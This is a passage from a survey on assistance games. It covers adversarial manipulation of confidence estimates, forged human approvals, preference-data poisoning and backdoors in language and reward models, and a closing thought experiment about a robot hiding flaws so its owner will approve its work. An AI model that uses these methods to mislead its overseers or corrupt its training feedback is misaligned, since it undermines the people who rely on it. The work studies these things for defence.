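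Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the point in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell objected that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that a small error might not matter much, because people who got 99.9% of the value of a perfect machine would probably still be far better off than with no machine. Yudkowsky replied that the machine doesn't have to be certain, because it stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He expects the average of its remaining beliefs to be disastrously far from human values. The article concludes that they disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

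The work on misspecification supports parts of both positions. Russell's 99.9% figure expresses error as the value people lose, but designers can only control how accurate their assumptions are, and Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in those assumptions can become a large error in the reward. However, Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of human bias often did much better than the standard one, so approximate models can still help. All of this evidence comes from proofs and small simulations, which don't measure how far from human values a highly capable machine would end up.

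### Whether there is a utility function to find

Both sides of that debate assume that people have a utility function, or something close enough to one. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a machine in an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. Its probabilities over the candidate functions add up to 1 even if no utility function can represent her values.

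Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If so, no single score can represent them all, and better data won't reveal the correct weights because there are none. The 2022 article gives more everyday reasons for doubt. People want different things at different times, want things without wanting their consequences, and change their minds when someone describes the same thing less favorably.

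Suppose Ruth prefers soup to curry 90% of the time, curry to pasta 90% of the time, and pasta to soup 90% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three meals the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. With enough data, the robot becomes almost certain that Ruth has no preference among the three, although she has a strong preference in every pair. A check for poor fit would easily detect the problem, since the predicted rate is 50% and the observed rate is 90%, but it wouldn't determine which meal the robot should cook.

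One alternative is to keep several objectives separate and accept that some options are neither better nor worse than others. Spizzirri considers this an improvement, but points out that the machine still has to choose one action, so it must weight the objectives, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and it can't ask every time. Defenders of assistance games could reply that a utility function need only be a good enough approximation for the decisions at hand, as it may well be when a robot chooses between soup and pasta. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and directs the objection mainly at autonomous systems whose actions change the world that their designers had in mind.

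## Inputs designed to distort confidence at the moment of decision

Ruth's robot misjudged her mother's jam by accident, but some people could gain from making a robot wrongly sure or wrongly unsure, and they can search for inputs that do this. Suppose the robot returns parcels that Ruth didn't order only if it is at least 90% sure she doesn't want them, and otherwise keeps them and pays the bill. A seller could then get paid for unordered goods by printing a label that leaves the robot unsure, without having to convince it that Ruth wants them.

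Most experiments on such attacks used image classifiers, and fewer used language models or reward models. None of the experiments described here tested an attack on an assistance game.

### Who distorts the estimate, and how

Someone manipulates a confidence estimate when they deliberately change what a machine sees, hears or learns from so that its stated confidence no longer matches how likely it is to be right. To describe an attack, one has to specify who carries it out, through which channel, within what limits, and whether it raises or lowers the stated confidence.

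The attacker might be a seller, a house guest, the author of a web page or another machine. This section covers attacks made through the input a machine receives when it makes a decision, such as a photograph, a parcel or a message. Attackers can also corrupt the feedback a machine learns from, and a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's errors without an attacker.

The limits cover how far the attacker can change the input, how much he knows about the model, and how often he can try. In a white-box attack he knows everything about the model, and in a black-box attack he can only send it inputs and see its answers. The change to the input needs a limit because someone who swaps the chipped cup for a different one hasn't fooled the robot about the chipped cup. Researchers who work with images usually allow each pixel to change by at most a small amount, ε.

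As for direction, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish overconfidence attacks from underconfidence attacks. They write both as one problem, in which the attacker picks a change δ to the input x:

minimise γ × U(x + δ), with δ no larger than ε

Here U is the machine's stated uncertainty. The attacker minimizes U when γ = 1 and maximizes it when γ = −1.

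False confidence makes a machine act without asking. False doubt can make it stall, flood people with questions or, like the robot with the parcel, fall back on a default that suits the attacker. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) treats forced doubt as a separate goal for attackers of factory maintenance agents, because an agent that hands every case to a human does no useful work. In Ruth's kitchen, false doubt could also lead the robot to ask less. If she gets 60 questions a day and starts answering carelessly, her β rises, and her noisier answers give the robot less reason to ask her about anything.

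An uncertainty estimate is harder to check than an answer because no single case has a true uncertainty to compare it with. Ledda and colleagues therefore look at many cases together and count an attack as successful if it breaks the link between high uncertainty and mistakes. With image labels, researchers can check for mistakes directly, but in value learning they would first need to know what the person whose values are being learned wants.

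### Why calibration gives no protection

Suppose the robot has made 1,000 decisions about cups with 99% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, so about 10 of them are wrong. With the earlier payoffs, a gain of 1 for throwing out an unwanted cup and a loss of 20 for throwing out a wanted one, it earns 0.79 points per cup on average. An attacker who finds one of the 10 bad cases can present it again, and the robot will lose 20 points every time. If the attacker does this once for every 1,000 ordinary cases, the robot's accuracy only falls from 99% to 98.9%.

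He doesn't need to understand the robot to do this. If he knows what Ruth wants and tries 100 new cases, chosen at random from those where the robot is 99% confident, he has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake. With 300 cases, his chance is 95%.

Calibration holds only on average over a set of cases, and the attacker decides which case comes next. This is a distribution shift chosen to be as harmful as possible. Arunkumar and colleagues' own defence has a similar limit. They proved a bound on how often it raises a false alarm about a healthy machine, but the bound applies to the average across machines, so the rate for the worst one could exceed it.

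Better calibration wouldn't remove the problem. If Ruth has a settled view about each cup, the robot is either right or wrong about each one, and 99% describes a group of cups it can't tell apart. To avoid the 10 mistakes, it would have to learn what distinguishes those cups from the other 990. Even then, it could be wrong about inputs that would only come up because someone designed them.

### How confidence can change while the answer stays the same

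A classifier with two options typically computes a score and converts it to a probability with the function σ from the Bradley–Terry rule. The sign of the score determines the answer, and its distance from zero determines the confidence. Scores of 1 and 5 give the same answer, but with 73% and 99.3% confidence respectively.

Small changes to an image can move the score a long way because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.4. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.001, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 4. A score of 1 becomes 5, though no person would see a difference in the image. An even smaller change is enough to create doubt, since lowering the score from 1 to 0.1 reduces the confidence from 73% to 52% without changing the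 answer.

Real networks aren't weighted sums, but over a short distance they behave roughly like one. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, used this to attack confidence alone:

x̃ = x ± ε × sign(∇κ)

The gradient ∇κ describes how the confidence κ responds to each pixel. The attacker uses it to compute a change to the image, scaled by ε, which he adds to raise confidence or subtracts to lower it. If the label changes, he halves ε and tries again. An ordinary attack has to push an image across the boundary between two labels, but this one succeeds to some degree even if it moves the image only a short way towards or away from that boundary.

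An attacker can remove disagreement within an ensemble in a similar way. Suppose five models estimate the chance that a cup is unwanted at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their average is 70%, and the spread between them is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. If a slightly altered picture leads all five to give 70%, the average is unchanged, but the ensemble now seems to have no epistemic uncertainty.

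### Experiments on image classifiers

Galil and El-Yaniv tested their attack on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The attack lowered the model's confidence when its answer was right and raised it when its answer was wrong. They then measured the error rate among the model's most confident answers, averaged over every share of answers that a user might accept.

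The attack raised the average error rate of ResNet50, a widely used network, from 7.0% to 43.7% when it could change each pixel by up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy over all the photographs stayed at 76.01%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. The attackers had no access to the network's internals and designed the changes on ten similar networks. The same attack was weaker against EfficientNet, which has a different design, and raised its rate from 6.9% to 18.5%. But when the attackers had full access to EfficientNet, nearly all of its 20% most confident answers were wrong.

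To do this, the attacker has to know which answers are right, unless he only wants one kind of decision. Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender whose model approves loans when its confidence is high enough. The attacker wants the model to have high confidence in every approval, whether or not the borrower will repay.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, a type of network that learns during training when to decline to answer. In one version, the error rate among the answers it gave rose from 0.67% to 8.29%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 93.54%. Training the network to decline therefore didn't secure its decisions about when to decline.

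Ledda and colleagues studied false confidence by itself. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and tested them on 600 familiar pictures mixed with 900 from categories the networks had never seen. Without an attack, the networks were more uncertain about the unfamiliar pictures, as they should be. When the attack was allowed to change those pictures enough, the networks became less uncertain about them than about the familiar ones, so a system that declined its most uncertain cases would have declined the familiar pictures first. The most effective attack pushed all of a model's varying predictions towards the label it already favoured. Ledda and colleagues also described underconfidence attacks but left testing them to later work.

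### Attacks on the choice of who decides

Learning to defer is the closest this research has come to the deference of the off-switch game. In such a system, a component called the rejector sends each case either to the main model or to one of several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, altered the images that the rejector saw. The model and the experts gave the same answers as before, so any loss of accuracy came from the rejector sending cases to the wrong place. The experiment used CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, and simulated experts who were right 94% of the time in their assigned categories. One expert was weak because it was assigned only a few categories.

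| Accuracy | No attack | Attack that misdirects cases | Attack that steers cases to the weak expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| System trained to resist attacks | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

Montreuil and colleagues suggest that one motive for steering is to send cases to a partner among the experts who is paid for each one. Ruth's robot could face a similar attack if it sometimes asked Sam or an online adviser. The attacker could profit by changing whom the robot defers to, without making it less willing to defer.

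Without an attack, the robust system was 5.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one. In a second test, on detecting objects in photographs, the loss was only 0.5 points, with the robust system scoring 43.9 and the ordinary one 44.4. Under attack, the robust system's score fell to 39.0 and the ordinary system's to 9.7. A theorem supports the training method by showing that, under certain conditions, a rejector that is close to optimal on the training objective also has close to the best possible worst-case performance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular case will go to the right expert, and the best possible worst-case performance may itself be poor.

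### Language models and reward models

A user can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower that percentage by altering the question, the instructions or the worked example, usually in ways meant to preserve the meaning. Average confidence fell by up to 30%, though two of their methods for altering questions lowered it by about 6 and 8 percentage points on average. Those two methods affected the answers more, changing 22% and 42% of the ones that had been correct. Most of the defences the researchers tried did nothing or made matters worse. They used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and did not test whether an attacker could raise confidence.

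Other ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty have a similar weakness. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) argue in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* that existing methods work mainly for conventional questions and do noticeably worse on unusual or adversarial ones.

An attacker who has had access to a model's training can control its uncertainty much more precisely. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor, a hidden response planted in a model during training and activated by a particular trigger in the input. The trigger changed the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers without changing which answer was most probable. This worked every time, with three kinds of trigger in four models. A test without the trigger would find nothing unusual, because the backdoor has no effect without it.

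Attacks on reward models have mostly targeted the score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless text that scores highly. They targeted the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. It gave reference answers from GPT-5 an average score of 17.5, and gave the gibberish from two versions of the attack average scores of 33.6 and 43.8. In the weaker version, 97.6% of the strings outscored the reference answer to the same prompt, and in the stronger version all of them did. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 16-point lead implies a prediction that a person would prefer the gibberish in all but about one in ten million comparisons. A reward model that outputs only a score gives no separate estimate of how uncertain that prediction is.

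Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models might reveal inputs designed to distort confidence. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement to find such failures. It trains a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low, then adds those answers to the training data. The search finds real weaknesses, but because it looks for disagreement, it misses answers that every member of the ensemble overrates, which are the ones an attacker trying to avoid detection would look for.

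### Whether Bayesian methods and ensembles resist better

A machine with good epistemic uncertainty should arguably resist these attacks, because it ought to be unsure about a doctored input unlike anything in its training data, but attackers can design inputs that lower the measured uncertainty too. In 2017 one group reported a detector that caught 96% of doctored images with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It used dropout, randomly switching off parts of a network and measuring how much the predictions varied. Ledda and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner got past it 98% of the time in the same year by designing images that also reduced this variation, although this took unusually large changes to the images.

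Later papers claimed that Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their own parameters, are naturally robust. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind several of these claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks. Some programs converted scores to probabilities twice. In others, numerical overflow made the gradient zero for many images, so the attack had no direction to follow. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, one Bayesian network's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2%.

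Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests with four Bayesian methods. One, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), is the closest available to exact Bayesian inference, but it is practical only for networks with at most a few hundred thousand parameters. In one test, half of the images were clean and half were doctored, and the network first rejected the images it was most uncertain about. Its score was its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over different rejection rates. Perfect detection would give 87.5, random rejection 50, and rejecting all the clean images first 12.5. In another test, networks trained on handwritten digits had to reject pictures of clothing, and the attack altered only the clothing pictures.

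| Average accuracy under the strongest attack (random rejection gives 50) | HMC | Three faster approximations |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting doctored digits | 60 | 18 to 27 |
| Detecting doctored pictures of clothing | 41 | 24 to 29 |
| Rejecting clothing among digits | 47 | 15 to 20 |

Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84 at rejecting clothing. Feng and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks have no meaningful robustness of their own. But HMC did clearly better than the approximations, so some of the failure may come from approximating the posterior. HMC doesn't solve the problem in practice, since it still did worse than random rejection in two of the three tests and doesn't scale to large systems.

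Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They designed their attacks against an ordinary network and then tested a Bayesian one on the resulting images. Their result may hold for attackers who don't know what kind of system they face, but it doesn't cover attacks designed for a Bayesian network.

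Two studies of ensembles had different results, but their comparisons and measures also differed. Ledda and colleagues compared several methods, and found ensembles of five networks the least robust and dropout the most. Their attacks reduced the variance between an ensemble's predictions to around a millionth, about a hundred times lower than with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with single networks, and measured how well confidence ranked right and wrong answers. They found that ensembles resisted attacks better than single networks, and larger ensembles better than smaller ones. In the ResNet50 experiment, an ensemble of five had an average error rate of 27.9% under attack, compared with 43.7% for one network. Ledda and colleagues also expected larger ensembles to do better. An ensemble probably makes an attacker's work harder, but attacks still seriously damaged every ensemble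 in these experiments.

### Training against attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from the most harmful altered inputs that its designers can find:

choose θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ), where δ is no larger than ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss. Feng and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only kind of defence against standard-sized changes to inputs that has held up over nearly a decade of testing. But the loss usually measures whether the answer is right, and Galil and El-Yaniv found that a network trained this way gained little protection against their attack on confidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a version that targets confidence by training on inputs designed to make the model as badly calibrated as possible.

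Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks its designers thought of, but doesn't guarantee protection against others. In Arunkumar and colleagues' tests with sensor readings, an attacker who adapted to the defence beat adversarial training 49% of the time and a detector of unusual readings 50% of the time.

### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the machine gives a set of answers instead of a probability. The method guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time.

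Suppose the robot has 99 past cases in which it learned whether Ruth wanted an item. For each, it calculates a score s(x, y), equal to 1 minus the probability it had given the right answer. It then takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new item, its set contains every answer with a score of at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If it gives "throw out" 65% and "keep" 35%, both are in the set, so it asks Ruth. If it gives them 90% and 10%, only "throw out" is in the set, so it throws the item out.

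The proof assumes only that the new case and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have come in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the robot's probabilities are, although bad probabilities make the sets larger.

However, the 90% covers all cases, not just those in which the robot acts. A set that contains both answers is always right. If the robot asks about half of 1,000 items and its sets are wrong for 100, all 100 mistakes are among the 500 items it handles without asking, so it gets 20% of those wrong. A designer who wants to limit that error rate needs selective prediction, which *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes as controlling the error rate among the cases where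 a system doesn't say "I don't know".

An attack breaks exchangeability, because the attacker altered the new case and left the old ones alone. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes too small to see can drastically reduce how often the sets contain the right answer. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee by assuming the worst about every input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) defines the method with a conservative score, which is no higher than the lowest score that any input within ε of the observed one would receive:

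s̲(x̃, y) ≤ min s(x′, y), over all x′ within ε of x̃

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains the reasoning behind most such methods. The prediction set for the clean input x would contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the attacker moved x by at most ε to x̃, then x is within ε of x̃, so the conservative score for the right answer can't be higher than the clean score. The robust set therefore contains the right answer whenever the clean set would have.

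Finding that lowest score is difficult for a neural network. Some methods verify the network mathematically, some average its output over many noisy copies of the input, and some use networks whose output can change only at a limited rate. *One Sample is Enough* needs only one noisy copy, but its guarantee applies to the average over the random noise, and an attacker can break it if the noise is fixed.

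All of these methods make the robot ask more. If the permitted changes could shift its probabilities by up to 15 percentage points, its set must contain every answer with a probability of at least 15%, so it now asks about an item that it is 80% sure Ruth doesn't want. With shifts of up to 30 points, it would ask about everything. The guarantee doesn't limit the size of the sets, so it gives no protection against an attacker who wants to create false doubt. It is also still an average over the cases that the attacker starts from, so an attacker who can choose the case as well as alter it can pick one of the 10% for which the set is wrong.

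Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, take a less conservative approach by also attacking the past cases used to set the threshold. If the strength of that attack is suitable, the share of sets that contain the right answer stays within a chosen tolerance over a range of later attack strengths. They also found that adversarial training made the sets smaller, so the two defences can complement each other.

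A limit of ε makes sense for noise on a photograph, but a seller can send Ruth anything he likes. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies a learner that faces a mixture of ordinary cases and cases an attacker chose without any limit. The learner can decline to answer, without penalty if the attacker chose the case, but it never finds out which cases those were. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives an algorithm for when the learner knows how ordinary cases are distributed. The algorithm keeps every rule that fits its past mistakes and measures how much ambiguity remains among them. It declines to answer if more than three-quarters of the ambiguity would remain whichever answer proved right. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more ambiguity if it were right, so every mistake removes at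 least a quarter.

These results hold for any attacker, even one who adapts to the learner's past answers, but they rely on assumptions that Ruth's robot couldn't count on. One of the learner's starting rules must be exactly right, which rules out misspecification. The learner must also see the true answer after every round, even when the attacker chose the case. Declining must carry no penalty on those cases, whereas Ruth would have to answer a question about every parcel.

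### From classifiers to assistance games

Experiments have directly shown that small changes to an image can distort a classifier's confidence without changing its answer, and can misdirect a system that learned when to defer to simulated experts. They have also shown that an attacker can lower some language models' stated confidence and make a leading reward model prefer gibberish. The claim that the same would happen to a robot in an assistance game is a three-step inference.

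The first step is to extend these results from labels to rewards. A robot with an exactly correct posterior over what Alice wants could still misjudge its confidence about its current situation, because it applies that posterior to the features its sensors report. In the earlier lava example, each square of lava was worth either −10 or +10, and a shortcut across one square saved 4 points. Suppose an attacker alters the ground so that the lava sensor reads 0.1 instead of 1. The average value of the lava is still zero, but its range shrinks from ±10 to ±1. A worst-case planner now values the shortcut at 3 instead of −6 and drives across. This extension seems fairly safe, because the result follows from the arithmetic and such sensors often rely on the kind of network that these experiments attacked.

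If the robot uses the off-switch rule, it also follows mathematically that a distorted estimate can stop it from deferring. With normally distributed beliefs and β = 1, a robot that expects its plan to be worth 1 asks Ruth only if its variance is at least 2. The unsure robot in the earlier example had a variance of 4, so an attacker who cut that variance by more than half without changing the robot's best guess would stop it from asking. Nobody knows how hard that would be in a working assistant. The reductions that Ledda and colleagues achieved can't be applied here because classifiers express their uncertainty about labels on a different scale.

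The least certain step is extending these results from a single decision to an ongoing relationship with a person. A classifier in these experiments gets one image and classifies it once, but Ruth's robot can pick up the cup and look at it from another side, so the attacker's pattern would have to work from there too. Ruth can also see the cup, and a change that fools a neural network may not fool her, so if she is in the room she may stop the robot before it reaches the bin. She can help much less if she sees only the robot's summary, or if the attack makes the robot so confident that it acts while she is out.

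## False feedback and influenced humans

An attacker can mislead the robot by altering what it learns about Ruth instead of altering the cup. The robot can then see the cup and apply Bayes' rule correctly, and still become sure of something false. This happens when the answers it took for Ruth's came from somebody else, or when somebody influenced Ruth before she gave them. The evidence on false feedback comes mostly from language models and small simulations. The work on influencing the person consists largely of proofs and toy examples, though some of it studies actual assistance games.

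### Forged approvals

Suppose Ruth is away, and the robot texts her to ask whether it may give a box of old papers to a clearance firm. Giving the box away is worth 1 to her if the papers are rubbish and −10 if they aren't, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. It should go ahead only if the odds that the papers are rubbish are better than 10 to 1, because at 10 to 1 the expected gain equals the expected loss.

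Ruth approves a good plan with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so each approval makes the odds that the plan is good 9 times higher. One approval brings them to 9 to 1, which isn't quite enough. The robot asks again the next day, a second approval brings the odds to 81 to 1, and the robot hands over the box.

But the firm had taken over Ruth's phone number and sent both messages. It would have sent the same messages regardless of what was in the box, so the odds are still even. The robot calculated that the plan was worth 0.87 on average, but the correct average was −4.5.

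A more suspicious robot might allow a 20% chance that the whole channel is compromised, in which case every reply is an approval. After n approvals, its odds are

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Approvals | Odds for the trusting robot | Odds for the suspicious robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

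The suspicious robot's odds peak at about 4.1 to 1 after the second approval. Further approvals move them back towards even, because the real Ruth would refuse one good plan in ten, so a longer run without a refusal is more likely to be forged. With these numbers, no run of approvals is enough if the robot puts the chance of a compromised channel above about 7.4%.

This protection has a drawback when nobody has tampered with Ruth's phone. The robot won't act even if she approves the plan ten times, so it needs a second source that the firm doesn't control. If she also approves in person, and is as reliable in person as by text, one approval of each kind gives odds of about 30 to 1. Two channels that each have a separate 20% chance of being compromised are only just enough, at 10.8 to 1. If anyone who controlled one channel would also control the other, the two count as a single channel and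 the limit of 4.1 to 1 applies again.

The suspicious robot also relies on a guess that a compromised channel never refuses, so a single refusal would convince it that the channel is honest. A firm that knew this would forge a refusal, because three approvals and a refusal would take the robot's odds to 81 to 1, while four approvals leave them at 3.6 to 1.

### Poisoned preference data

A few false comparisons scattered at random among thousands mostly do a reward model little harm, but an attacker who concentrates them on one subject can make the model both wrong and more certain about that subject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 comparisons out of 10,000 concern the storage of medicines, and that annotators preferred the careful answer in 18 of them. An attacker adds 50 forged comparisons that favour the careless answer, about 0.5% of the data. Now 52 out of 70 favour the careless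 answer, and a Bradley–Terry model goes from predicting that 90% of people prefer the careful answer to predicting that 74% prefer the careless one. The standard error of the estimated score difference, which measures how far off the estimate might be, falls from about 0.75 to 0.27 because the model now has more data on medicines.

Experiments from 2024 found that corrupting even a small share of the training data could matter. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on looking inside reward models, describes one in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparison pairs planted a backdoor in a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In another, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate the result. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models in eight scenarios. It reports that the effect of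 poisoning grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, and that larger models weren't always more resistant.

Later papers examine how much access an attacker needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how many false comparisons an attacker needs to impose a chosen behaviour, in both RLHF and DPO. The nearest real counterpart to the forged text messages is the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and votes on the answers, could make lasting changes to a model that everyone else uses.

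A large share of false data doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, though. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that, in a test with 10% poisoned pairs, the preference the models had learned carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

Few of these studies checked whether a measure of uncertainty would have detected the problem, and the little evidence there is isn't encouraging. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) corrupted the training of image generators with harmless-looking poisoned pairs, and they report that the usual checks on training data don't detect them.

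*Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) suggests that a classifier's own uncertainty can fail to reveal poisoned data. It describes Bayesian neural networks trained on data that included poisoned examples. Their uncertainty helped to identify these examples when they were rare, but worked less well as their share rose, because the networks had learned them as part of the normal pattern. The paper proposes training the detector on separate data known to be clean, which requires someone to verify that data by other means.

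### Honest answers from hand-picked people

An attacker can distort feedback without forging any of it. Suppose Ruth tends to call health advice unsafe, Sam tends to call political answers unsafe, and each has time to judge one answer. An attacker who assigns the answers can get two "unsafe" verdicts by giving Ruth the health answer and Sam the political one, or two "safe" verdicts by swapping them.

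*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used recorded judgements of chatbot conversations to simulate an organiser who chose which people judged which conversations. In the main design, 104 people each judged three conversations, and each conversation got three judgements. The organiser used people's past answers to predict who would object to which conversations, and assigned them accordingly. It couldn't change how many conversations each person judged, or how many men and women judged each conversation. A language model then learned from the answers, which were all truthful. In one split of the data, the share of new conversations it flagged as unsafe rose from 15.64% to 72.37%.

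That was by far the largest effect. In another split, the share rose from 0% to 5.02%. Two designs with a larger dataset gave estimated rises of about 9 and 6 percentage points, though the 6-point rise could have been due to chance. Ratings of danger in road videos moved in whichever direction the organiser wanted, but only by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

None of the labels here are false, so a filter for false labels would find nothing. The learner goes wrong because it treats the people who answered as if they had not been chosen for their opinions. In the video experiment, Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap between models steered up and models steered down by making some of the assignments with a rule that ignored everyone's past judgements.

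### Learning from partly corrupted feedback

A learner can try to limit the damage from false labels without knowing which labels are false. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat false labels as rare outliers. Their method can adjust for individual comparisons that don't fit, but each adjustment adds a penalty, which keeps adjustments rare. They proved that the method converges on the true reward as the dataset grows, provided the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, the condition allows false labels to increase from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million, but not to remain at 1% of the data.

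*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) considers an attacker who can corrupt a fixed share ε of the data, both the labels and the descriptions of the options. The learner fits a reward, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit worst, fits again to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. In the more general versions, it then builds a set of plausible rewards around the result and picks a policy that does well under the worst of them.

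This protection depends on how well the data covers the options. If it covers them evenly, the upper bound on the loss grows almost in proportion to ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted. Under weaker assumptions, the bound grows with √ε or ε^(1/4). At 1% corruption, these factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by constants that grow with the length of the task.

The medicines example shows why coverage matters. A learner allowed to discard 50 comparisons would discard the ones that fit worst. Most of the comparisons about medicines are forged, so it would throw out the 18 honest votes for the careful answer. Corruption is hardest to correct where there is little honest evidence, which is also where it is most important that a machine report low confidence.

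In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) directly measured the effect of false labels on stated confidence. Their simulated learner keeps a confidence set, a range of reward parameters meant to contain the true ones. An attacker sees each honest label and can flip up to C of them. The learner gives less weight to comparisons involving things it has little information about, and fixes each weight before it receives the label. This limits how far any one label can shift the estimate to some amount χ, so C false labels can shift it by at most χC. The learner widens its confidence set by that much.

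In runs of 6,000 comparisons, 80 flipped labels (1.3%) pushed the true reward out of a naive learner's confidence set in all ten trials. When the learner also had to learn the effects of its actions, 60 flipped labels were enough. Learners that allowed for corruption kept the true reward in their sets every time. But the naive learner could lose less value over the run than they did, because its set was smaller, so a developer who looked only at performance might have chosen it.

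These learners judged plans by CVaR, the average over the worst share α of outcomes, and Ni and Lai's bound shows that this sort of caution makes false feedback more expensive. Over K comparisons, the total value lost relative to the best plan is at most of the order of

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where d is the number of features in the reward and κ reflects how much a comparison reveals about it. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning and the second is the cost of the flips. Moving from the plain average (α = 1) to the worst fifth of outcomes (α = 0.2) multiplies the first term by about 2.2 and the second by 5. A false label about a rare disaster does more harm to a learner that plans around rare disasters.

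The learner also has to know a cap on C in advance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to resist a limited number of flips, and it likewise starts from a budget for the attacker. This budget serves the same purpose as the 20% did for the suspicious robot. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the machine learns less than it could from honest people.

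### Influencing the person

In the cases so far, false evidence entered between the person and the machine, but it can also start with the person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when a robot serves several people, they may have reasons to misrepresent what they want. If Ruth likes the kitchen at 20 degrees and Sam likes it at 18, and the robot averages their requests, Ruth can get 20 by asking for 22.

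People can also be sincere but easy to steer. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people form preferences on the spot from cues in the situation, especially on questions of value. Whoever controls those cues has some control over the evidence, and an assistant controls many of them.

In an early thought experiment about assistance games, a robot builds houses for an owner who can approve each one or have it torn down. If the robot works openly, 80% of its houses are flawless and worth 10 to her, and she has the rest torn down, which is worth 0. The robot can also hide the flaws. It thinks she is equally likely to mind this or enjoy it. If she minds, approving a house with hidden flaws is worth -100 to her, and if she enjoys it, the house is worth 11.

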